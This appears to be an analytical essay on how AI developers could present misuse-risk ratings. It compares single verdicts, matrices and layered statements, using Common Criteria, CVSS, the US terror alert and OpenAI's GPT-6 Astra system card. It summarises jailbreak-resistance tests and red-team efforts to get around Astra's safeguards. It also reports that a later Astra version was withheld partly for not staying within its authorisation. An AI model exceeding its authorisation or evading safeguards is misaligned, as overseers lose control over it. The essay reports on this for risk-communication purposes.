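All three formats would use the same words for the same amounts of risk, and the sum of the cells would determine the verdict. Half of the readers would also see a numerical range beside each word. If the ranges helped everyone equally, the researchers would know that vague words were a bigger problem than the layout.

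Each ordinary adult would read statements in only one format, assigned at random. If 50% of readers answered a question correctly with one format and 60% with another, the researchers would need about 390 readers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Professionals are harder to recruit, and about 93 per format would be enough only for a larger difference, such as 50% against 70%.

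Researchers could learn more from each professional in the AI experiment by copying a trial described in *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*. Health professionals at a workshop in Kenya received evidence on three topics, each in a different format. Professionals in the AI experiment could likewise read about three invented models, each in a different format. The order of the formats would have to vary, because someone who has just read a matrix may notice gaps in a verdict that they would otherwise have missed.

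The questions would keep the different outcomes apart:

| Outcome | Question | How to score the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding a fact** | How high is the risk from expert teams with vetted accounts? | The rating in that cell, or "it doesn't say" for readers of the verdict |
| **Ranking** | Which of these two models adds more expected harm? | The order in the researchers' estimates, or "can't tell" if the statement doesn't settle it |
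| **Choosing** | Would better filters, stricter vetting or stronger protection of the weights reduce the risk most? | The best measure according to the estimates, with "can't tell" counted separately from a wrong answer |
| **Meaning** | What is the yearly chance of a successful attack if the risk is "low"? | The spread of the answers among readers who saw no ranges |
| **Trust** | How far do you trust this rating, and the company behind it? | Whether trust is higher when the stated evidence is better |
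| **Memory** | A week later, what did the statement conclude? | The overall rating and any important exception |

Some pairs of models should be easy to compare because one model is lower in every cell, while others should involve a trade-off. This would test the explanation for the conflicting hospital studies. For the question about meaning, the researchers could follow the drug-leaflet trials in *Words or numbers?*, which asked people to estimate the probability of a side effect as a percentage. They could also ask readers how confident they are that they know when to rely on a rating, which *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health chatbots, measured separately from general trust.

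Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish what would count as a failure for each format:

| Format | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Single verdict** | Readers apply "low" to attackers and routes it doesn't cover, and choose worse measures than readers of the layered statement, without ranking or remembering the models any better |
| **Matrix** | Readers rank the models less accurately than readers of the verdict, or remember the highest cell as the overall rating |
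| **Layered statement** | Readers do no better than readers of the verdict on questions about particular cells, or no better than readers of the matrix at ranking models |

People in an experiment also read more carefully than they would at work, because they are paid to answer questions. The researchers could give some readers the layered statement with a link to the matrix and record how many open it. If hardly anyone did, the layered statement would work as a single verdict for most readers, however well people understood the matrix when shown it.

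## Single and detailed ratings in computer security and terrorism alerts

Some rating systems have been in public use for years, whereas experiments on readers last minutes or days. Three of these systems reduced a complicated judgement about attackers to one label: the certificates of the Common Criteria scheme, the CVSS score for software flaws, and the colour-coded terrorism alert in the United States. Each label caused problems, and officials or standards bodies changed it. These changes were not controlled tests, so they are weaker evidence of why a format failed than an experiment would be.

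### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria, a laboratory tests whether a product such as a smart card can withstand attackers of a stated strength by estimating the "attack potential" that each possible attack requires. The scheme's manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), assigns points to five factors. The last two columns of this table score two invented attacks on the same product.

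| Factor | Points available | A patient individual | A well-equipped team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Over six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| **Expertise** | 0 (none) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Proficient: 3 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Public: 0 | Shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 |
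| **Opportunity** | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| **Equipment** | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | | **22** | **20** |

A total of 0 to 9 is rated "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". Both attacks are therefore rated High, although they have little else in common. The product's maker could hinder the individual by limiting access, and the team by guarding the product's design documents. The maker would need the five separate scores to know which to do.

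The points measure how hard an attack is, not how likely anyone is to try it. The manual discusses attackers' motivation but gives it no points, because motivation is difficult to convert into a probability except at the extremes. The manual also says that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

One of the manual's examples shows how much room there is for judgement. Users of a computer system choose a number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. That leaves 5,026 four-digit possibilities, so an attacker would need 2,513 guesses on average. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours.

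According to the manual, someone with no expertise could do this with standard equipment and "easy" access, for a total of 1 point. But its table gives 1 point for an attack that takes one to seven days and another for easy access, so the total should be 2. "Easy" also means less than a day of access. If the attacker has to be at the terminal for all 42 hours, access is "moderate" and the total is 5. All three totals fall in the lowest band, so the band is more reliable than the number.

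Evaluators combine the results of many attacks into one result using a worst-case rule. A product said to resist High attackers fails if a single attack rated at 21 points succeeds, however many other attacks it withstood. According to the manual, even this rule can be too lenient, because several weaknesses that are hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together.

AI may lower some of these totals after a laboratory has issued a certificate. Slides from May 2026 by the industry standards body GlobalPlatform (2026) list AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find and exploit a flaw. If an agent cut the patient individual's work from over six months to three weeks, the attack would score 4 points for time instead of 19, and its rating would drop from High to Basic even though the product hadn't changed.

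### The assurance level on the certificate

Buyers who look at a Common Criteria certificate are more likely to notice its Evaluation Assurance Level, which ranges from EAL1 to EAL7, than any attack score. The level specifies how much evidence the maker had to supply and how rigorously the laboratory examined it. A higher level gives buyers more reason to believe that the product does what its maker claims, but those claims may be modest, so a product with few security features can have a higher EAL than one with many.

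People understandably read the level as a measure of strength, because the numbers run from low to high and each level includes a minimum test against attackers. EAL4 requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, and EAL5 requires resistance to Moderate ones.

However, a maker can add a harder test without moving up a level. Smart cards often have an EAL4 certificate plus a test against High attackers, and their makers advertise this as "EAL4+". An operating system can also be "EAL4+" because its maker added a requirement for handling reports of flaws. The plus sign doesn't show which requirement the maker added, so two products with the same label may have been tested against attackers two bands apart.

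A pass at one band also does not show how a product would fare against stronger attackers. The Swedish certification body, FMV, explains that a test of resistance to Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. If a certificate mentions no weakness that a strong attacker could exploit, the reason may simply be that nobody looked for one.

The European Union's newer certification scheme, which builds on Common Criteria, partly addresses the confusion. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how demanding the test against attackers was rather than on the EAL. The label is still one word, but it describes what most buyers thought the EAL measured.

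Developers of AI models could make the same mistake if they combined the thoroughness of their tests and the level of risk into one rating. An evaluation can find a high or low risk however careful it is. Evidence tags beside the risk ratings would keep the two separate.

The five factors would suit only part of a misuse matrix. An evaluator could use them to estimate how hard it is to get past a model's filters or steal its weights, because the target is the developer's own system and a laboratory can try the attack. They would not measure uplift, because the target is someone else and nobody can carry out a biological attack to check the estimate.

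### Two software flaws with similar scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of computer-security response teams, maintains it. Under version 3.1, which many organisations still use, an assessor makes eight choices about a flaw, including where an attacker has to be, what privileges they need and what damage could follow. A line of text called the vector records these choices, and a formula turns them into the score.

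The flaws below show how much a score can hide. The first is an example from *Prioritizing patching*, an article by Matt Wixey for the security company Sophos. The second is from *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) by NIST, the US standards institute that runs a national database of flaws. The numbers in brackets are the weights that CVSS version 3.1 gives each choice.

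| Choice | CVE-2023-30063 | CVE-2023-28793 |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the attacker must be** | Anywhere on the network (0.85) | On the computer itself (0.55) |
| **Complexity of the attack** | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| **Privileges needed** | None (0.85) | A basic account (0.62) |
| **Action by another user** | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| **Loss of confidentiality** | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
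| **Loss of integrity** | None (0) | High (0.56) |
| **Loss of availability** | None (0) | High (0.56) |
| **Score** | **7.5** | **7.8** |

The eighth choice, scope, concerns whether the damage can spread beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. For both flaws it can't, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this formula for such cases:

> Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
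>
> Exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × user action
>
> Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The first flaw's impact of 3.595 and exploitability of 3.887 add up to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. The second flaw's impact of 5.873 and exploitability of 1.835 add up to 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8. Both published scores are therefore correct.

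The vectors show that a stranger on the internet might be able to exploit the first flaw, while the second is useful only to someone who already has an account on the computer. A small company whose few staff trust each other should probably start by repairing the first. A university with thousands of student accounts on shared machines might reasonably start with the second. Someone who saw only the scores would lack this information and would repair the second flaw first in both places.

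Some information is inevitably lost, because the eight choices allow 2,592 different vectors but there are only 101 possible scores from 0.0 to 10.0. The two flaws' scores are also too close together to distinguish the flaws reliably. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that the designers intended scores to be accurate only to within half a point.

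Assessors can disagree by much more than that. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) includes a flaw that NIST and HiddenLayer, the security company that reported it, rated differently on four of the eight items. They disagreed about whether a user had to do something for the attack to work, and about all three kinds of damage. The formula gives 9.9 for one set of choices and 5.4 for the other. Readers can tell from the scores that the assessors disagreed, but they need the vectors to see what the disagreement was about.

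### Why people quote the score

A single score has practical advantages. Wixey reports that the number of flaws published each year rose from 18,325 in 2020 to 29,065 in 2023, and that a typical organisation can repair only about 15% of each month's new ones. No security team could study thousands of vectors a month. Rule-makers can also use a score as a fixed threshold. According to FIRST, a system fails the payment-card industry's security rules if it has any flaw that scores 4.0 or more.

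FIRST never intended the score to travel alone. Its guide to version 2 already specified that ["the vector should always be displayed"](FIRST) with it.

The guide to version 3.1 repeats the requirement, and FIRST put "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk" in a heading. Neither seems to have changed readers' habits much. FedTech's *Inside the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Latest Update*, a trade article about version 3, said that most users look only at the score. That is a journalist's impression, not a survey finding, but specialists had the same complaint. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in 2018 that too many organisations treated the basic score as the risk they faced.

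Developers who publish a headline with a matrix should therefore not assume that readers will use both. Even if a rule requires the publisher to present the two together, a journalist or a buyer can still copy only the headline.

### Replacing the score with a decision

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon object to the CVSS formula itself, not only to careless reading of its scores. They argue that nobody has justified the formula, either formally or with data. They cite research in which a high score did not predict which flaws attackers would commonly exploit, and other research in which analysts interpreted the parts of the score inconsistently.

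Their alternative is SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which they first proposed in 2019. An organisation answers a short series of questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how exposed its systems are and whether a successful attack could endanger people. The answers lead through a decision tree to an action, such as "defer", rather than to a score.

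A company that writes software has to decide whether to produce a repair, and a hospital that uses the software has to decide when to install the repair. Spring and colleagues give each its own decision tree. They want a documented reason for any difference between trees, and few enough reader groups to manage.

SSVC can support the case for either a detailed format or a short one, because it rejects a single rating for everybody but still gives each reader a one-word answer. Applied to AI, the same approach would use one matrix to produce separate recommendations for the people who approve vetted accounts and the people who guard the weights. Each group would get a recommendation suited to its own decision without having to weigh the matrix's nine cells.

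The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended SSVC in 2022 and has its own version of the tree for the federal government. Official adoption doesn't show that organisations using SSVC suffer fewer attacks. Spring and colleagues called their trees hypotheses that needed testing. A tree can also hide a questionable judgement, because someone has to decide in advance which combinations of answers lead to "defer".

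### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST kept the score in version 4.0, released in November 2023, but changed its name to show what had gone into it. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists four names:

- **CVSS-B** covers only the basic features of the flaw.
- **CVSS-BT** adds current threats, such as whether attackers are exploiting it.
- **CVSS-BE** adds the user's own circumstances.
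- **CVSS-BTE** includes all three.

In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the basic score assumes a reasonable worst case with no protective measures in place, so it resembles an AI capability level. The fuller versions are closer to residual risk. An AI developer could easily make a similar distinction by writing "High (before safeguards)" or "Low (public product only)" instead of just "High" or "Low". A reader who copied the slightly longer label would copy the qualification too.

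Version 4.0 also divides some of the old choices. Assessors now rate damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, instead of using the confusing choice called scope. New optional entries cover matters such as human safety and whether an attack can run automatically. These entries don't affect the score, so FIRST could add detail for readers who need it without making the number harder to interpret.

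Under FIRST (2023), the calculation uses the most severe values when an assessor has no information about threats or local circumstances, so anyone who wants a lower score has to supply evidence. A similar default would stop an AI developer from lowering its overall rating by leaving a cell blank, but it might also produce many alarming ratings for state programmes, where evidence is scarcest.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

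In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government introduced a terrorism alert with five levels, from green ("low") through blue, yellow and orange to red ("severe"). FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted in 2009 that the government had never lowered the alert to green or blue. Two of the five levels therefore had no practical use, and yellow became the normal state.

By then, the alert level had also stopped changing. The Associated Press (2009) reported that it last changed in 2006, when police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain. In August 2009, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) page showed yellow for the country and orange for all flights, and advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit, stay vigilant and report suspicious activity. The levels were the same in November 2010. People could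 not tell from the colour what the threat was, where it was or what to do differently from the day before.

A task force of 17 people, including politicians from both parties, police executives and security experts, spent the summer of 2009 reviewing the system. It delivered its report in a public conference call on 15 September, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). The members agreed that there was at best public indifference to the system and at worst "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system", in words reprinted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*.

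According to the blog post *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), the task force still saw "enduring merit" in a warning system and identified two main audiences, the public and institutions. It recommended three levels instead of five, but its members could not agree on whether to keep the colours.

The difference between the two audiences helps explain why the same colour could be useful to one and not to the other. A police force or an airport can decide in advance which measures to take at "orange", so the word is enough to trigger them. A member of the public has no such list. AI developers also use capability levels as internal triggers, then publish them for readers who have no procedures for responding to them.

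Much of the distrust also had little to do with the number of levels. Critics had complained that the government used the alert for political purposes. The task force wanted published criteria for changing the level, a procedure for applying them to new information, and another for giving the public the supporting evidence, according to an extract from its report on the website Security Debrief. The system had also lacked its own staff to manage a crisis. A matrix without published criteria or supporting evidence could have lost the public's confidence just as easily.

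The alert did contain one useful distinction, the separate level for flights. Yet many people who sent comments to the review associated the whole system with airports (BanderasNews, 2009). This may be because travellers heard about it there, or because people remembered the highest individual rating as if it were the overall one. The comments don't show which explanation is right, since they came only from people who chose to write in.

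In 2011, the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Each alert describes the threat, names the places or kinds of transport concerned when the government can reveal them, and recommends what to do. An alert is either "elevated", for a credible threat, or "imminent", for one that is also specific and about to happen. It also has an expiry date, so it can't stay in place for years just because officials are reluctant to lower the alert level.

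The old label had always been on, but under the new format an alert required a specific or credible threat, and by late 2015 the government had not issued any. It then added a looser kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that didn't qualify. A matrix could have a similar gap if developers left a cell empty whenever they lacked specific evidence, because they would have nowhere to report a general worry about state programmes. AI ratings should probably have expiry dates as well.

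### How many past cases each rating can draw on

The comparison with AI is weakest where a rating depends on past incidents. Researchers can check CVSS scores against what attackers did. Suppose attackers exploit 10% of the flaws with high scores and 5% of the others. Researchers would need about 435 flaws in each group, or 870 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the 2023 rate, that many flaws appear in eleven days, although researchers would then have to wait to see which ones attackers used. Part of the record already exists, since CISA (2022) refers to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

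Common Criteria laboratories have a different advantage because they can test an attack themselves instead of waiting for a criminal to try it.

The terrorism alert had neither. Attacks were rare, and when the government raised the level and nothing happened, nobody could tell whether the threat had been false or the precautions had worked. Ratings of biological misuse have the same problem. The alert is therefore the closest of the three to the risk that worries AI developers most, and it is the one that lost its readers' confidence.

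Cyber misuse is in between, since Anthropic's study of banned accounts shows enough cases to count. A developer could predict how many serious cases it will find in each attacker class over the next six months, then publish the actual numbers. It would also have to report changes in its monitoring, since these could affect the counts.

No developer could run such a check for catastrophic biological misuse, and a score with a decimal point would mislead readers, who would reasonably assume that a biological risk score of 7.5 rested on the kind of record that exists for software flaws.

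## A headline with the matrix beneath it

A developer can publish a layered statement, which puts a short headline verdict above the matrix and gives the rule that connects them. People in a hurry can read just the headline, and anyone making a particular decision can look up the cell they need.

### The parts of a layered statement

For the invented model Heron, a layered statement could begin like this:

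> Heron poses a moderate misuse risk because expert teams might abuse vetted accounts and states might steal the weights. This overall rating is the highest in the table below. The risk from novices is low or very low by every route.

The reader gets the rating, the rule (the worst cell sets the rating) and the two cells that determined the result. If the developer later tightened its vetting and the headline stayed at "moderate", readers could see from the named cells that the risk of theft was keeping it there.

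The full matrix comes next. Each cell has:

- a rating, or the words "not assessed" if nobody has done the work;
- a tag for the evidence, such as a trial or a few specialists' opinions;
- the safeguards that the author assumed were running;
- the date of the assessment.

If an author has a rating but won't publish it, the cell should read "withheld", because readers would otherwise think nobody had assessed the risk. A cell can also contain a test result without a rating. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which a model carried out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying.

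### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good real example for this format because the help it gives with cyberattacks depends heavily on the user's access. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, which roughly means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models as High. The company also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and released the model two days later.

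Part of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering advice. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they had Astra adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke through the access controls of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

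The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results may be compatible, since the targets differed and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in its own tests. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and the card describes only two of these in-house successes. So the designation involved some judgement, and readers can't tell that from the word "Critical".

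Most users can't get this kind of help. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. On tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw), Astra completed 2.4% with the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

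These tasks measured how useful Astra was to defenders, so 2.4% isn't the success rate of someone trying to trick it. OpenAI tested that separately, with prompts designed to get past the refusals of earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts without the filters that normally add protection. Four outside organisations also looked for ways around the full safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find some, and the company took measures against them.

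### The same claim in three forms

As a single verdict, the finding would be:

> GPT-6 Astra has Critical cyber capability.

A matrix is harder to write than a headline. OpenAI considers "both well-resourced actors and smaller operations" in its cyber assessment, but the card gives no rating for either. In this table, "unrated" means the card gives no rating for that attacker and route.

| Access route | Novices | Expert teams | State programmes | Published evidence about the route |
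|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public product, default safeguards** | Unrated | Unrated | Unrated | Completes 2.4% of exploit tasks; refuses 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts without filters |
| **Daybreak Blue** | Unrated | Unrated | Unrated | Completes 92% of exploit tasks; OpenAI vets the users |
| **OpenAI staff** | Unrated | Unrated | Unrated | Monitoring and access controls, but no estimate of misuse by staff |
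| **Stolen weights** | Unrated | Unrated | Unrated | Security measures, but no estimate of the chance of theft |

All twelve cells are empty. A "low" rating for novices using the public product would be a guess. The product completes few exploit tasks, but its completion rate doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could get from the model or how much damage they could do with it.

OpenAI may well have some of the missing ratings. The company's leaders relied on an internal Safeguards Report when they decided to release Astra, and OpenAI withholds parts of it that could help attackers. It could probably still publish a broad rating such as "low for well-resourced attackers using Daybreak Blue" without revealing much to attackers.

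Using only what OpenAI has published, the layered statement would be:

> GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability is Critical before safeguards. OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient for release, but its system card gives no rating for any class of attacker.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Rule** | A model is Critical if it meets either of two published conditions. OpenAI decides separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. The card has no rule for combining attackers and routes. |
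| **Deciding cell** | Not published |
| **Evidence** | In-house attacks on a browser and an operating system; outside tests by Irregular, with no success against fully hardened targets |
| **Safeguards assumed** | Refusals, filters and monitoring on the public product; vetting and looser limits for Daybreak Blue |
| **Date** | 3 September 2026 |
| **Matrix** | The twelve cells above |

This is less tidy than the verdict, but it prevents the most likely misunderstanding, that the released product poses a critical risk. It doesn't show whether a state with stolen weights is a bigger worry than a criminal with someone else's Daybreak account.

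OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already does something similar by reducing the card to seven points and linking to the full version. The first point gives the Critical designation and the extra protections. To turn this into a layered statement, OpenAI would have to add ratings for attacker classes and access routes, the rule for combining them, and the cell that determined the result.

### What changed by November

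OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), one reason was that the model did not stay within its authorisation as well as the company wanted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Astra was still Critical, but Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported several changes:

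- In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new Astra managed to run its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.
- OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks.
- In early tests, the new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

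The risk from the public product could therefore have gone up or down. The September and November verdicts are both "Critical", so someone comparing them might assume that nothing had changed.

The single verdict worked better for Sol. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol as High in September and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in November, so readers could tell from the ratings alone that the cheaper model had become much more capable. In the browser test, GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, almost as often as Astra.

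A matrix for Astra alone would also have left out an important access route, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced the model, which was trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported OpenAI's claim that the model beats GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The model went first to some customers in Daybreak Red, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes as a source of specialised models for authorised security testing.

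A dishonest security professional would probably prefer Daybreak Red to any version of Astra. A developer should therefore publish one matrix covering all its current models and name the model available through each access route.

### Readers who stop at the headline

One objection is that most readers will never reach the matrix. Experience with software flaws supports this, since many people quoted the CVSS score without the line of details that was supposed to accompany it.

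Press coverage of OpenAI's models suggests that even the headline may change as people repeat it. OpenAI's Critical level describes capability, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* referred to a "threat level", and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* to GPT-6 Cyber's "cybersecurity risk rating". Of the four, only Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) kept the idea of a capability threshold.

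All four articles mentioned the safeguards or access restrictions. The sample is tiny and not random, but it suggests that writers may keep facts about safeguards more reliably than the distinction between capability and risk.

The best reply is to write the headline for people who will read nothing else. It should include the most important cell and show whether the rating accounts for safeguards. One hospital experiment offers indirect evidence for this approach, since people chose better when the researchers made the most important measure easier to evaluate. Nobody appears to have tested it with AI risk statements. It is also unproven that these readers would be no worse off than with a bare verdict. They might trust the headline more because it has a detailed table beneath it, even if the table is mostly guesswork.

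### Rows and rules that flatter the author

Developers can influence the result by splitting attacker classes, or by seeing the ratings first and then choosing the rule that gives the most favorable headline.

To guard against this, a developer could publish its rows, columns and rule before testing. That would help readers spot later changes. They could see how Anthropic had changed CB-2, for example, only because the company had published both definitions. However, no study appears to show that developers who commit to a rule in advance produce more accurate ratings.

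A ban on changes would be too strict, because tests become less useful as models improve. In Astra's card, OpenAI explains that it retired two cyber tests because models had become too good at them. It also changed how it scores another, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that the public version could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. These may have been good decisions, and outsiders can examine the reasons for them. A developer that publishes only a verdict makes the same choices about attackers, tests and weighting, but can leave them all out.

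### A "low" without its attacker

Suppose a developer rates the risk from novices as "low" and the risk from expert teams as "moderate". A spokesperson, or a journalist in a hurry, could quote the "low" rating as if it covered all attackers. Publishing more ratings makes it easier to pick out a reassuring one.

The biology part of the GPT-6.2 card contains a finding that someone could misuse in this way. Turner reports that OpenAI had two leading experts in pandemic science ask a version of Astra without safeguards for ideas about new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to simulate an attacker with no specialised knowledge, and concluded that the model was weak at inventing such threats. Without the description of the attacker, this conclusion seems to apply to all attackers, but a skilled one asking more precise questions might have got more out of the model. Turner quoted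 both the description and the conclusion, so careful readers can keep them together.

Authors can write each rating as a phrase that still makes sense when copied, such as "low for novices using the public product". They can also put the matrix's worst cell in the headline, so that the most visible rating isn't the most reassuring one. The support for both measures is argument rather than evidence. FIRST did something similar when it added letters to the names of CVSS scores, but that doesn't show that people quote the scores more carefully. A headline based on the worst cell could also make people think that every attacker poses that much risk, so it needs to name the attacker too.

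### Who answers for twelve cells

A developer that gives a single verdict has one judgement to defend. With a matrix, it can answer criticism of one cell by pointing to the others, and different teams may have written different rows. If a cell turns out to be wrong, the people who approved the release can say they relied on the whole table.

A layered statement keeps one overall judgement, so a named person or committee can sign it. Under a worst-cell rule, whoever signs can't keep a "low" headline after accepting that one cell is "moderate", and can't lower the headline without saying which cell improved.

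The challenges and corrections to Anthropic's February ratings are modest evidence that detailed reasoning and a definite rating can work together. They don't show that signing makes anyone more careful, a claim that still rests on argument rather than evidence.

In the Astra case, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The leaders would still be responsible for that decision if OpenAI published ratings for each attacker class, and critics could ask which risk they had accepted.

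### Comparing developers

Two developers' layered statements could be impossible to compare because their "novices" might have very different training. Similarly, "smaller operations" in OpenAI's card might mean one person or a gang of twenty. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a few reference attackers, each with a stated skill level, team size, budget and amount of time. Each developer could add its own rows below the shared ones, but the overall rating for comparison would use only the shared rows.

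The matrix would have to list routes by who runs the model and which safeguards are on, since product names differ. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would both count as vetted access. The developers would still need to describe what each programme allows, because one might permit work that the other blocks.

They would also need the same baseline. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that security researchers complain Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. If those models are the baseline, Astra's public product may add little to what attackers can already do.

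A shared rule, chosen before testing, would stop one company from reporting its worst cell while another reports its average. Even then, the ratings would be comparable only if the tests were comparable too. If another developer had used the public marking for SEC-bench Pro, its score would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's, which used OpenAI's improved marking. Agreement on technical scales seems possible, since OpenAI is working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its rules.

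The last requirement is a reviewer whom the developer doesn't control. Outside bodies tested several parts of Astra, including its ability to attack systems and its refusals of biology requests. A reviewer of the whole statement would have a different job:

- check that the rows, routes and rule are the ones that the developer registered;
- examine the withheld evidence;
- recalculate the headline from the cells.

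This would catch a convenient change of rule or an arithmetic mistake, but it wouldn't make the estimate for state programmes more certain, because the reviewer would have little more evidence about them than the developer has.

Shared definitions also have drawbacks. A company that discovers a new kind of attacker may have to wait for the others to agree before adding it to the common table, and a poor definition could last for years because changing it would spoil the comparison. Publishing ratings under both the old and new definitions for a transition year would make changes easier.

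### When one form is enough

A single verdict is better when the reader already has a procedure for acting on it. OpenAI's engineers don't need a table of attackers to know that a Critical model requires stricter isolation before anyone in the company uses it. A law that triggers an inspection when a model reaches a set level also requires only the level, although legislators need a much fuller analysis to choose it. Most of the public can do nothing about the security of model weights or the vetting of researchers, so a plain sentence on whether the safeguards count is probably more useful to them than a twelve-cell matrix.

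The full matrix is better for people who decide where to spend money or whom to give access. An overall rating that depends on stolen weights could mislead a manager who approves Daybreak accounts, and one that depends on novices could mislead a security team. An outside reviewer also needs every cell. These readers can also use a layered statement, but its headline adds little for them.

Ministers, corporate buyers and journalists need a short answer but may also have to explain or question it. The layered statement suits them best, provided the author has enough ratings to combine. If half the cells in the row for state attackers are marked "not assessed", a developer that uses the worst-cell rule can't honestly announce an overall "low". It could publish its worst rating so far as a minimum and say which ratings are missing, or publish the matrix without a headline until it has finished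 the assessments.
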